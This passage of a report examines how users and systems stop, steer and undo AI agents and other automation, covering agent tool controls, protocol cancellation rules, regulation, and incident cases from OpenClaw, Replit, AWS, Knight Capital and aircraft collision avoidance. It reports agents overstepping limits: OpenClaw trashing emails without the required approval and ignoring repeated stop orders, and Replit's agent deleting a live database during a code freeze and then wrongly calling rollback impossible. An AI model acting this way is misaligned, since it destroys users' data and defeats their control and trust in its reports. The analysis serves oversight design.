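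Users may also have too little time to react. Wang and colleagues list a programming agent that deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, a fifth as long as the median turn. They classify this incident under "insufficient control", meaning that users can't easily pause, redirect or constrain an agent. The same category includes an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting a Gmail inbox despite repeated orders to stop.

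Only 0.8% of the customers' tool calls in Anthropic's data appeared to be irreversible. In Waghmare and Sufi's register, by contrast, more than half of the tools that change anything are irreversible, so agents seem to mostly use harmless ones. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, an agent making 100 calls would still have a 55% chance of making at least one (author's calculation), though in practice they probably cluster in certain jobs.

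Claude made these classifications too, and it couldn't distinguish real actions from tests. It classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks as involving a person, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats these percentages as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### Steering, stopping and going back

Someone who does notice a mistake has several controls. *Get an agent back on track*, a guide for users of Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code, describes the following.

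| Control | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Steer with a message | Lets the agent finish its active tool call, then gives it the correction | Everything the agent has done |
| Stop and send | Cancels the request and sends the new message at once | Everything the agent has done |
| Undo pending edits | Reverts chosen file edits | The conversation, and changes from terminal commands |
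| Edit an earlier request | Reverts file changes from that request onwards, then runs the new wording | Effects outside the project's files |
| Restore a checkpoint | Returns files and conversation to an earlier point | Terminal commands, network requests, deployments and changes to other services |
| Fork | Starts a second conversation from an earlier point | All files, which both conversations may share |

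The guide recommends steering if the agent's current actions are safe but mistaken, and stopping if the next one could do damage. This is sensible for programming, but the better choice depends heavily on what a single tool call does. Suppose one call emails the wrong date to all 40 guests, and the user's correction arrives after 20 messages have gone out. If she steers, the call finishes and all 40 guests get the wrong date. If she stops the request, perhaps only 20 do, but she may not know which 20 need a correction.

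The guide suggests that after an emergency stop, users ask the agent to list the commands it has completed and their effects, and then to wait. It also tells users to find the earliest point where the work went wrong and to separate the correct work from the rest. This resembles selective repair, except that a person traces the dependencies.

Forking a conversation to try a correction preserves the original. But if both conversations share a folder, two agents can edit the same files under different instructions, and one may overwrite the other's work. The guide recommends separate copies of the project in that case.

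Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, offer similar controls. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a Claude Code user can pause or stop the agent at any time. Claude Code can also rewind the conversation, the files or both, but this undoes only file edits made with the agent's own editing tools, not changes made by shell commands. This is a large exception, since more than 45% of the tool calls in *SWE-chat* were shell commands, mostly for handling files and Git, although many of those only read something.

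In early 2026, Codex began letting users choose between sending a message into the current turn and queuing it for the next. Queuing works well for an addition, such as another test to write, but poorly for correcting a wrong date, because the agent keeps using that date until the turn ends. OpenAI advises users to save their work in Git before and after each task so that they can restore files.

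### Four treatments of a second message

Developers who build their own agents have to decide in advance how the agent will handle a message that arrives while it is working. LangChain's *Double texting* lists four options for agents built with LangGraph. These come with the company's paid deployment service, so developers who use only the free toolkit have to write their own.

The next table applies them to the event on the wrong date. The agent has emailed the guests but hasn't paid the deposit when the principal writes, "The 19th, not the 12th."

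| Treatment | What happens to the message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enqueue (the default) | The agent reads it after finishing the current run | The agent pays the deposit for the 12th first |
| Reject | The system refuses it | The agent pays the deposit, and the principal must write again |
| Interrupt | The agent stops, keeps its progress and reads the message | No deposit yet, and the agent still has a record of the emails |
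| Roll back | The system discards the run and starts a new one from the message | No deposit yet, but the agent has no record of the emails |

By the earlier figures, moving the event costs 110 if the agent repairs forward before the deposit and 320 afterwards. The default setting therefore costs the principal 210 more than an interruption would. The default is still reasonable for a chatbot, where a second message often just adds to the first and finishing an answer harms nobody.

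When an agent is interrupted, a tool call may have started but not finished, and LangChain leaves it to the developer to handle or remove such calls. Removing an unfinished call from the context is risky if the call has an outside effect, because the external service may still complete it. For example, a payment could go through with no trace in the agent's record.

The fourth treatment, rollback, does worst in this example, although its name sounds the most promising. LangChain's *Rollback Concurrent* explains that the system deletes the first run from its database and that nobody can restart that run. In its own example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and then in New York, and only the second question remains after the rollback. Nothing is lost there, because the agent had at most looked something up.

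For the event, however, the system also deletes the original request. "The 19th, not the 12th" then arrives as the first message of a new task, and the agent can't tell what should happen on the 19th. If the principal repeats the whole request, the agent books a second room, orders a second set of badges and sends a new invitation that doesn't mention the first. It has no reason to cancel the room for the 12th. This rollback restores the context but not the world state, so it suits agents that only read.

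### Agents that keep working after a stop

A user who stops one agent may leave others running. In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48% of sessions. Since an update in early 2026, pressing the escape key in Claude Code has stopped the main agent but not subagents in the background. The user needs a separate command to stop those. This keeps a long test run going when the user meant to interrupt something else. But if the main agent has misunderstood the task, its subagents have probably misunderstood it too.

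Restoring files doesn't solve the problem either, because a subagent that is still working may write its next edit into the restored files. It is safer to stop every agent, check that they have stopped, and then restore the files.

### Cancelling a tool call

A tool may keep running after the agent that called it stops. In the Model Context Protocol, the agent's side is called the client and the tool's side the server. The protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) rules, in force since July 28, 2026, let a client cancel only requests it issued. A server may send a cancellation only to close a subscription, a stream of updates that the client had asked for. Under the previous version of the protocol (2025), either side could cancel a request it had issued.

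A server that receives a cancellation should stop the work, free its resources and send no response. It may ignore the message if it doesn't recognize the request, has already finished, or can't cancel that kind of work. The client should ignore any response that arrives later.

These rules keep the exchange tidy, but they can hide what a correction needs to know. Suppose the agent asks a payment service for the deposit of 200, and the principal corrects the date a second later. The agent sends a cancellation. There are three possibilities:

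- The service had not started, so no money moves and no response comes.
- The service stopped partway, for example after reserving the money but before transferring it. No response comes.
- The service had already paid. It ignores the cancellation, and the client should ignore its receipt.

If both sides follow the recommendations, the agent learns nothing from any of the three. The last two recommendations are not absolute requirements, so a careful developer could keep the late receipt. Otherwise, the agent has to look up the payment before it does anything else.

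A server can't assume that a cancellation means the principal has changed her mind. If client and server communicate over the web, closing the connection signals cancellation, and the server must treat any disconnection that way, so a dropped connection can halt work that nobody wanted to stop. Developers should also set a time limit on every request and cancel any that exceed it.

How quickly the work stops depends on the tool's code. The Model Context Protocol's toolkit for the Ruby programming language never forcibly ends a tool. It passes the tool a marker that changes when a cancellation arrives, and a long-running tool has to keep checking the marker to stop early. A tool that sends 40 emails without checking it will send all 40, even if the cancellation arrives after the first.

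### Cancelling a longer task

When work takes too long for a single reply, a server can return a task number and let the client ask about progress. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks extension* has a separate request for cancelling these tasks. The server must acknowledge the request but does not have to stop the work. The task may still show as "working" afterwards, and it may end as "completed" instead of "cancelled" if the work finished first.

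An acknowledgement therefore confirms only that the server has received the request. A final status of "cancelled" means that the task ended before completion, not that the server reversed what it had already done. If the task was to book a room and order food, the room may already have been booked when the task ended, and that booking would still need to be cancelled separately.

The extension lets a client discard its record of a task as soon as it has requested cancellation. This saves memory and is harmless if the task only ran a calculation. An agent that has to repair the task's consequences should instead keep the task number and keep checking the status until it is final. It shouldn't wait too long between checks, because servers may delete old tasks.

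The extension has no way to revise a running task. A client can send information partway through only in answer to a question from the server, which should ignore answers to questions it hasn't asked. To change the booking date, the client has to cancel the task and start another. The first task may continue after the server acknowledges the cancellation, so it could book the 12th while the second books the 19th.

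### Cancelling work by another agent

Agent2Agent is a protocol for handing tasks to other agents rather than to tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, each task has its own number, state, history and results. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists cancellation among the basic operations, and General Intelligence Systems' copy includes an error for tasks that the receiving agent can't cancel.

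Products differ in what they report after a cancellation. Google Cloud's *Method* page for cancelling a task tells developers to expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documentation says the service returns the task's state after the cancellation, or an error if the task had already ended. From that error, the client learns that its request came too late and that it has finished work to deal with.

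Who may cancel a task also depends on the product. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* instructions require a caller with limited rights to have permission to run agents. The server identifies the user from their login, not from a name in the message. Without that identity check, one user's agent could stop another user's task by claiming to act for that user.

Work delegated to another agent is harder to undo than a tool call, because the protocol lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools. Suppose the planning agent delegates the catering to an outside agent and then cancels. The planning agent may know that the task ended, but not whether the outside agent had already ordered from a supplier or paid for extra staff. Only the outside agent has that record, so it must also compensate for those actions. If it has passed part of the job to a third agent, it must cancel that part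 too. The planning agent should therefore request a list of completed actions when it cancels, and agree on this with the outside agent before delegating anything.

### Legal and developer rules

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A button that freezes an agent after 20 of 40 emails would halt it, but not in a safe state.

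This is hard for an agent that works through other companies' services, because the protocols above let those services keep running. Its developer would have to choose services that do stop, or divide the work so that no single unfinished call does harm.

The duty covers only high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess credit, so an agent that plans events or writes ordinary software would usually fall outside it. It was due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in certain products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

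Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Anthropic argues in its study that it is too early to prescribe specific forms of oversight, and that requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and gains from lighter rules, but its account of approval fatigue supports its argument against compulsory approval. It prefers to judge oversight by whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, which its interruption figures don't measure.

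Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document that sets out how Claude should behave, advises Claude to raise doubts before starting a task rather than abandon it midway, because unfinished work can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. It compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation she has doubts about rather than stop halfway through.

That advice concerns the agent's own doubts. If a legitimate principal orders a stop, Claude should, under the constitution, comply and voice any disagreement openly. In the event example, Claude should question an odd date before sending any invitations. If the principal orders it to stop after 20 emails, it should stop and tell her that 20 guests have an invitation and 20 don't.

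OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should handle conflicting instructions. In its 2025 versions, instructions from OpenAI outrank those from the developer of an application, which outrank those from the user. If two instructions have the same rank, the later one prevails. Text the model finds on a website or in an email has no authority by default.

So if a user writes "the 19th, not the 12th", the new date replaces the original. The correction doesn't override a developer's rule against changing bookings after payment, and a guest's reply of "let's make it the 19th" doesn't change the user's instruction. But rank and message order don't always identify the right principal. If the head of events and the finance director both write to the agent as users, whoever writes last decides the date, even if the company gave that decision to the other person.

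## Investigations of software incidents

Four incidents show how stop buttons and undo commands can fail without anyone noticing until someone urgently needs them. Two involve language-model agents. The other two involve conventional automation, but people with access to the systems' records have described them in much more detail.

| Case | Directive | Error | Attempted correction | Main source |
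|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Suggest which emails to delete, and wait for approval | The agent deleted emails without approval | Three messages telling it to stop | The user's posts |
| Replit, July 2025 | Change nothing during a code freeze | The agent deleted a live database | A rollback that the agent had called impossible | The user's posts |
| Amazon DynamoDB, October 2025 | Apply a plan of network addresses | The plan had gone out of date | A newer plan | The company's summary |
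| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Install new trading code on eight servers | One server kept the old code | Removing the new code from the other seven | A regulator's order |

Like other accident records, these cases can't show how often corrections fail, because people don't report stop messages that work at once. They also can't show which kind of failure is most common, or whether agents are harder to correct than ordinary software.

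### A rule lost in a summary

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through a messaging app. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran it on a Mac mini. In posts on X that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, she describes asking the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and telling it "don't action until I tell you to."

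The agent began moving emails to the trash in bulk. In Yue's screenshot, one of its commands includes a comment about trashing everything from before February 15 that wasn't on its keep list. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued until she ran to the Mac mini and ended its processes there.

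Two safeguards failed. The agent acted without the approval Yue had required, then continued after she told it to stop.

Yue blames the missing approval on compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When this context window fills up, compaction replaces older text with a summary so that the agent can keep working. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture as a JPEG, which discards detail. Everything the agent reads takes up space in the window, so a large inbox can push out the instruction about how to treat it.

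A condition is easy to lose in this way. The summary "Reviewing the inbox for emails to archive or delete" would describe the work fairly but omit the one clause that made it safe.

Yue had used the same method for weeks on a small test inbox, which was apparently never large enough to trigger compaction. Those weeks therefore showed only that the agent followed the rule while the rule was still in its context. A proper test would have needed a run long enough to fill the context window.

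An agent can also lose a correction when its context is compacted. Suppose the instruction to hold an event on the 12th is in a file that the agent rereads after every compaction, but the message moving it to the 19th is only in the chat. If the summary omits that message, the agent will go back to planning for the 12th, perhaps after booking a room for the 19th. A correction should therefore go wherever the agent keeps the instruction it replaces.

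OpenClaw has a file for this purpose, MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction. After the incident, the agent apologised and recorded there that it must show its plan and get approval before acting. This keeps the rule from being lost in the next summary but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. A more reliable safeguard would be an email tool that blocks deletions until the user confirms them outside the chat, because it would work even if the rule were no longer in the model's context.

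Compaction may not be the whole explanation. *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (Windows Central) quotes a later reply in which Yue says she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but may have missed one. Tom's Hardware also reports that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts, so it may have treated the new inbox as part of the same job. The agent's apology doesn't settle the cause, because a model writes an apology afterwards from the text it still has, which may not include what led to the deletion.

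### Why the stop messages failed

PC Gamer quotes an unnamed person who told Yue on X that the agent would have aborted if she had just said "stop", although with several tasks queued she would have had to say it several times. PC Gamer notes that Yue's screenshots show variations on the command but never "stop" on its own.

The program's release notes support the reply. Within days of the incident, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent, and accepted exclamation marks after them. The developers would be unlikely to have added these phrases if the program had already recognized them, so it probably treated Yue's messages as ordinary conversation.

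It is less clear what happened to Yue's messages next. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* describes a later version, in which the program by default passes an ordinary message to the model at its next step. Under other settings, the message waits until the current run ends. If Yue's messages were waiting, they did not reach the model in time, and a different setting would have helped. If they did reach it, the model did not follow three plain orders, and no change to the queue would have helped.

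Matching whole messages instead of single words prevents a request to find a hotel near a bus stop from halting the agent. But someone watching her emails disappear doesn't check a list of approved phrases before typing. The later version recognizes all three of Yue's messages, though it still requires a stop phrase to be the entire message, so "stop, those are my tax records" would apparently still go to the model as conversation. A stop button would avoid this problem because the user wouldn't have to type anything.

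A recognized stop command can also leave running a background process that the agent started. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to end it, so users who have just lost control of an agent depend on that agent to finish stopping.

Nearly everything known about the case comes from Yue, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that none of it is real. The accounts also disagree about the damage. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives the figure as hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. These are all versions of one person's story, so having several of them adds little to the story's credibility. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages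 for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover her emails, but it is unclear whether she did.

The case also illustrates how incidents are selected. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue's post had close to 10 million views, and much of the interest came from her job. The AI Incident Database created its entry almost four months later, based on a single news article. If the same thing had happened to someone less prominent, it might never have entered a database.

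### A rollback that the agent called impossible

An agent is a poor source on whether the damage it has done can be reversed. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application over 12 days with the programming agent of Replit, a company that hosts such projects. By his account, he had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

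As in Yue's case, the evidence comes mainly from the user's posts, and secondhand accounts vary. Windows Central reports in one sentence that the agent deleted a code base and then lied to cover its tracks. Whether the agent deleted code or live data matters for recovery, because developers often have copies of their code elsewhere, while live data may exist only in the database and its backups. Calling the agent's false statement about rollback a lie assumes that the agent had correct information and concealed it, but the statement could just as well have been a guess.

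The agent was no authority on whether the deletion could be reversed. That depends on which backups the hosting company keeps and whether the user can restore them. An agent may not have access to this information, but a language model asked about it will usually answer anyway.

Checking for a backup takes little time compared with rebuilding the data. If checking takes half an hour and rebuilding takes 40 hours, checking is worthwhile when there is more than a 1.25% chance that the agent is wrong (author's calculation). The user should check before the agent does any further work, because rebuilding the database may overwrite data needed for the recovery. If the platform allows it, restoring the backup to a separate copy is safer still, since the user can compare that copy with the current database before replacing anything.

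Wrongly describing a planned deletion as reversible is more dangerous than wrongly describing a finished deletion as permanent, because the user may approve the deletion and find out too late that the data is lost. After the other mistake, a sceptical user can still recover the data. An agent should base either description on information from the service that holds the backups, or on a successful test of restoring them.

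### An old plan that overwrote a newer one

In the next case, the correction took effect, but a program still working from the old instruction then reversed it. Many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, used an automated system to keep those addresses current, and its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how that system failed on the night of October 19, 2025.

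A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three programs called Enactors applied the plans to each of the service's endpoints, the named points where other programs reach it. The Enactors worked independently so that the others could continue if one failed. In this report's terms, a plan is a directive, and each new plan corrects the one before it. The old plan was correct when the Planner wrote it but became wrong as conditions changed.

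The table follows two of the Enactors, one unusually slow and one fast. The plan numbers are invented.

| Event | Plan at the main endpoint |
|---|---|
| The slow Enactor takes plan 100 and checks that it is newer than the last plan applied | 99 |
| It has to retry at several other endpoints, while the Planner writes plans up to 150 | 99 |
| The fast Enactor applies plan 150 to every endpoint | 150 |
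| The fast Enactor starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans | 150 |
| The slow Enactor reaches the main endpoint and applies plan 100 | 100 |
| The clean-up deletes plan 100 | None |

DynamoDB's name in that region no longer led to any addresses, so programs could not connect to it. The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply newer plans, the usual way to correct the record, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

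### Checking the version at the moment of writing

The slow Enactor checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer. The result was correct then but out of date by the time the Enactor reached the main endpoint, which makes it a stale read. Even a thorough check at the start can't detect a plan applied later.

AWS had protected endpoints from receiving a mixture of two plans by having each Enactor change an endpoint in a single transaction. The main endpoint therefore received all of plan 100. But each transaction covered only one change, not an Enactor's whole run from its first check to its last endpoint, and the two runs together were not serializable. If one Enactor had finished before the other began, plan 150 would have ended up in place whichever went first, because either the fast Enactor would have replaced plan 100 or the slow one's check would have found plan 150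 and ruled out plan 100.

To prevent this, the system that stores the addresses could compare plan numbers as it makes the change, and accept a new plan only if its number was higher than that of the plan already in place. When the slow Enactor submitted plan 100, the system would reject it because plan 150 was already in place.

The comparison and the change have to be one indivisible step. If the slow Enactor checked again just before writing, the gap between check and write would be shorter, but another plan could still be applied during it. The slow Enactor could find plan 99 in place, the fast one could then apply plan 150, and the slow one could overwrite that with plan 100.

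Optimistic retry is stricter, because a write succeeds only if the version is still the one the writer last read. This would also have stopped plan 100, because the slow Enactor had read 99 and the store now held 150. If an Enactor reads 99, another applies plan 120, and the first then submits plan 150, the higher-number rule accepts plan 150, but the stricter rule makes the first Enactor read again. The higher-number rule is enough for plans like these, which replace each other completely. An agent that adds 10 to a stock count needs the stricter rule, because the new value depends on the old one.

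Neither rule checks whether the newer plan is a good one. If plan 150 turned out to be faulty, engineers who wanted plan 100 back would have to reissue its contents as plan 151, because the store would reject plan 100 as out of date.

The clean-up needed its own check for whether a plan was in use. It deleted plan 100 because the plan was old, although an endpoint was using it. With that check, DynamoDB would have been left with outdated addresses instead of none, and some of them might still have worked.

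Designers could use the same method to correct a group of agents. Suppose the instruction to hold the event on the 12th is directive 1 and the change to the 19th is directive 2. The catering agent hasn't received the change and submits a food order labelled with directive 1. An ordering tool that checks for the current directive number would refuse the order, so the correction would take effect even though the message never reached the agent. The check would not affect food the agent ordered before the number changed.

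### Consequences of a corrected record

Engineers identified the DNS fault within 50 minutes and had restored all the addresses by 2:25 am, a little over two and a half hours after the outage began. But the disruption lasted until 2:20 pm because other systems had meanwhile reacted to the missing database.

One of them manages the physical servers on which customers' virtual machines run. It holds a lease on each server and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While the database was unreachable, leases gradually expired. When the database came back, the system tried to re-establish so many leases that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. The engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and by 5:28 am the system had re-established its leases.

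New virtual machines then started before their network settings had reached them. Another system tested them, wrongly marked some as faulty and took them out of service, then put them back when they passed a later test. Engineers eventually switched off the automatic removals. Each of these problems needed its own repair because correcting the original error did not undo its effects.

AWS's account is strong evidence for the sequence of events because its engineers had the logs and gave times to the minute. But it is the company's description of its own failure, and it doesn't explain why one Enactor was so slow. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the timing fault before turning them on again, but it didn't say whether the fix would be a version check.

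### Removing the right code from seven servers

Manual repair worked at Amazon, but one attempt at it made the damage worse at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated the incident of August 1, 2012, and described it in detail in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

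Knight had a program that received customers' orders, divided them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. To take part in a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote new code for this program. The code reacted to a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had activated a function called Power Peg years earlier. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted the shares already traded and didn't retest Power Peg. Without that count, Power Peg no longer stopped when it had filled an order.

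Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require anyone to check the work. When the scheme opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders to the market. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached Power Peg.

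Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

| | Seven servers | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | New code handles flagged orders correctly | Old code starts Power Peg |
| After the attempt | Old code starts Power Peg | Old code starts Power Peg |

The staff restored only the old code, and customers' orders kept arriving with the flag set. Returning to the last version that worked is usually reasonable, and this one had been harmless for nine years because nothing activated Power Peg. Now that the flag was back in use, the old code was no longer safe. If the orders were spread evenly over the servers, the share that started Power Peg rose from one in eight to all of them (author's calculation). The SEC found that removing the new code worsened the problem,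 but didn't say when this happened or how much of the loss it caused.

An agent that rolls back its own work can cause a new problem if something else has come to depend on the newer version. For example, it might restore an old version of a booking form while another agent is still sending data meant for the new one, which the old form may not be able to handle. The agent has to check for such dependencies before restoring anything.

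Knight could instead have copied the new code to the eighth server or cleared the flag, but either fix required someone to know the cause. It could have disconnected the program from the market without knowing the cause. That would have left customers' orders unfilled and Knight holding shares it didn't want, but Knight would have stopped accumulating more. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

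Delay was expensive. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. It lost over $460 million on them, an average of around $10 million per minute of trading (author's calculations).

From 8:01 am, about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. If it had been, the software could have halted trading even if nobody understood the fault.

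Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It tightened the controls on that system without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere, and the SEC criticised it for making changes that only stopped the same problem from happening again. A similar objection applies to OpenClaw's longer list of stop phrases, which now includes the words Yue used but may still omit words that other users would choose.

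The SEC's account is the most independent of the four because it comes from outside the company and rests on an official investigation. However, no court tested its findings, because Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying them (SEC, 2013). The SEC was also deciding whether Knight had broken a rule on risk controls, and it focused more on missing procedures than on the engineers' reasoning. It is therefore unclear what the engineers believed was wrong when they removed the new code, or whether anything they could see at the time would have warned them against removing it.

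## Collision avoidance in aircraft, where instructions are reversed in flight

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), an automated system that issues directives to pilots, tracks what happens next, and can reverse a directive while a pilot is following it. The general name for such systems is ACAS. The idea dates to 1955, and the United States decided in 1981 to introduce TCAS (*ACAS Safety Letter*, 2022). *ACAS Safety Letter* describes these systems as a last resort, because air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart. TCAS works independently of the controllers, so a pilot can receive contradictory directives from TCAS and a controller within seconds.

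### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Each aircraft has a transponder, a radio that transmits its identity and altitude when signalled. TCAS signals the transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates every second when each aircraft will be closest. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes two kinds of message. At high altitude, a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") comes about 48 seconds before the closest approach. Pilots should then look out for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet. A resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", comes about 35 seconds before the closest approach and is a directive about vertical movement only.

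The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that the two TCAS units coordinate through a data link between their transponders, because neither aircraft would be any safer if both climbed. A unit that has chosen to climb sends a message that rules out climbing for the other. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment. Every transponder has a unique number, and the aircraft with the higher number then switches direction. Both units have the numbers and the rule, so they don't have to negotiate.

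### Strengthening, weakening and reversing

TCAS keeps recalculating after the first advisory and can change it. The table shows how version 7.0, the version in use in 2002, could change an advisory to climb.

| Change | Announcement | Vertical speed required |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Climb, climb" | At least 1,500 feet per minute upwards |
| Strengthened | "Increase climb, increase climb" | At least 2,500 feet per minute upwards |
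| Weakened | "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" | A lower rate, shown on an instrument |
| Reversed | "Descend, descend now" | At least 1,500 feet per minute downwards |

A reversal takes time that the aircraft may not have. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, 35 seconds from their closest approach, and one receives an advisory to climb. Its pilot takes five seconds to react and then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. After 15 seconds, TCAS can keep the advisory or reverse it. If TCAS reverses it, the pilot needs another five seconds to react and then descends at the same rate. The table shows how many feet apart the aircraft are at the end of the 35 seconds, depending on what the other aircraft does (author's calculation, which ignores the time an aircraft needs to change speed).

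| | Other aircraft stays level | Other aircraft also climbs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the advisory | 750 | 0 |
| Reverse it after 15 seconds | 0 | 750 |

A reversal at the wrong moment can therefore cause the collision it should prevent. According to the BFU, version 7.0 reverses an advisory only under four conditions:

- The predicted distance at the closest approach is greater in the new direction than in the old one, and greater than 100 feet (30 metres).
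- The aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
- At least nine seconds have passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds remain before the predicted collision.

The BFU explains that these conditions prevent frequent reversals, which would make pilots trust the system less.

### An order to the wrong aircraft

On January 31, 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft were converging near Yaizu, Japan. Flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board, was climbing after take-off from Tokyo. Flight 958, a DC-10, was flying to Tokyo's Narita airport. A trainee controller who wanted the DC-10 to descend gave the order to the 747 instead. The journalist Andrzej Jeziorski, citing Japanese press reports, writes that the trainee's supervisor also used a wrong flight number when ordering a descent.

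The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) describes how the 747's pilot obeyed the controller and kept descending after TCAS advised a climb. The DC-10's pilot followed his own advisory to descend, so both aircraft were descending. *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* confirms that the two TCAS units had coordinated their advisories and that the aircraft would have separated if both pilots had complied.

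According to Aviation Safety Network, the 747's pilot finally put his aircraft into a steep dive and missed the DC-10 by 105 to 165 metres sideways and 20 to 60 metres vertically. The manoeuvre injured 88 passengers and 12 crew on the 747. The journalist David Fullbrook (2002) instead puts the distance at 10 metres and credits the DC-10's pilot with avoiding the collision.

The controller's order was reasonable for the aircraft he had in mind, but the 747's crew couldn't tell from it that he meant a different aircraft. Their TCAS advisory was the first sign of a problem with the order, and they had no clear rule for which to follow.

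### Überlingen, second by second

Seventeen months later, on the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at about 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. Their paths crossed at right angles. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for both.

Only one controller was working there. His colleague had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched off the main telephone lines for maintenance, and he didn't know that the work had also disabled the warning that would have appeared on his screen. He was moving between two workstations because a delayed Airbus needed guidance to another airport.

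The next table follows the BFU's reconstruction.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A controller in Karlsruhe receives a warning of the conflict but can't reach Zurich by telephone |
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The Zurich controller orders the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev's pilot starts to descend. In the same second, TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing |
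| 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 30 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops getting faster |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 27 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the controls forward again |
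| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" to the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev, and the copilot points this out |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The BFU's appendices, which include *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, place the start of the Tupolev's descent two seconds earlier. By either timing, the crew had already committed to the controller's order when the advisory arrived.

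The controller repeated his order to descend because the Tupolev's crew hadn't acknowledged it, although they were already obeying it. The repeated order came just as they were questioning the descent, and it seems to have persuaded them to continue. He then told them there was traffic at 36,000 feet on their right, but the Boeing was on their left.

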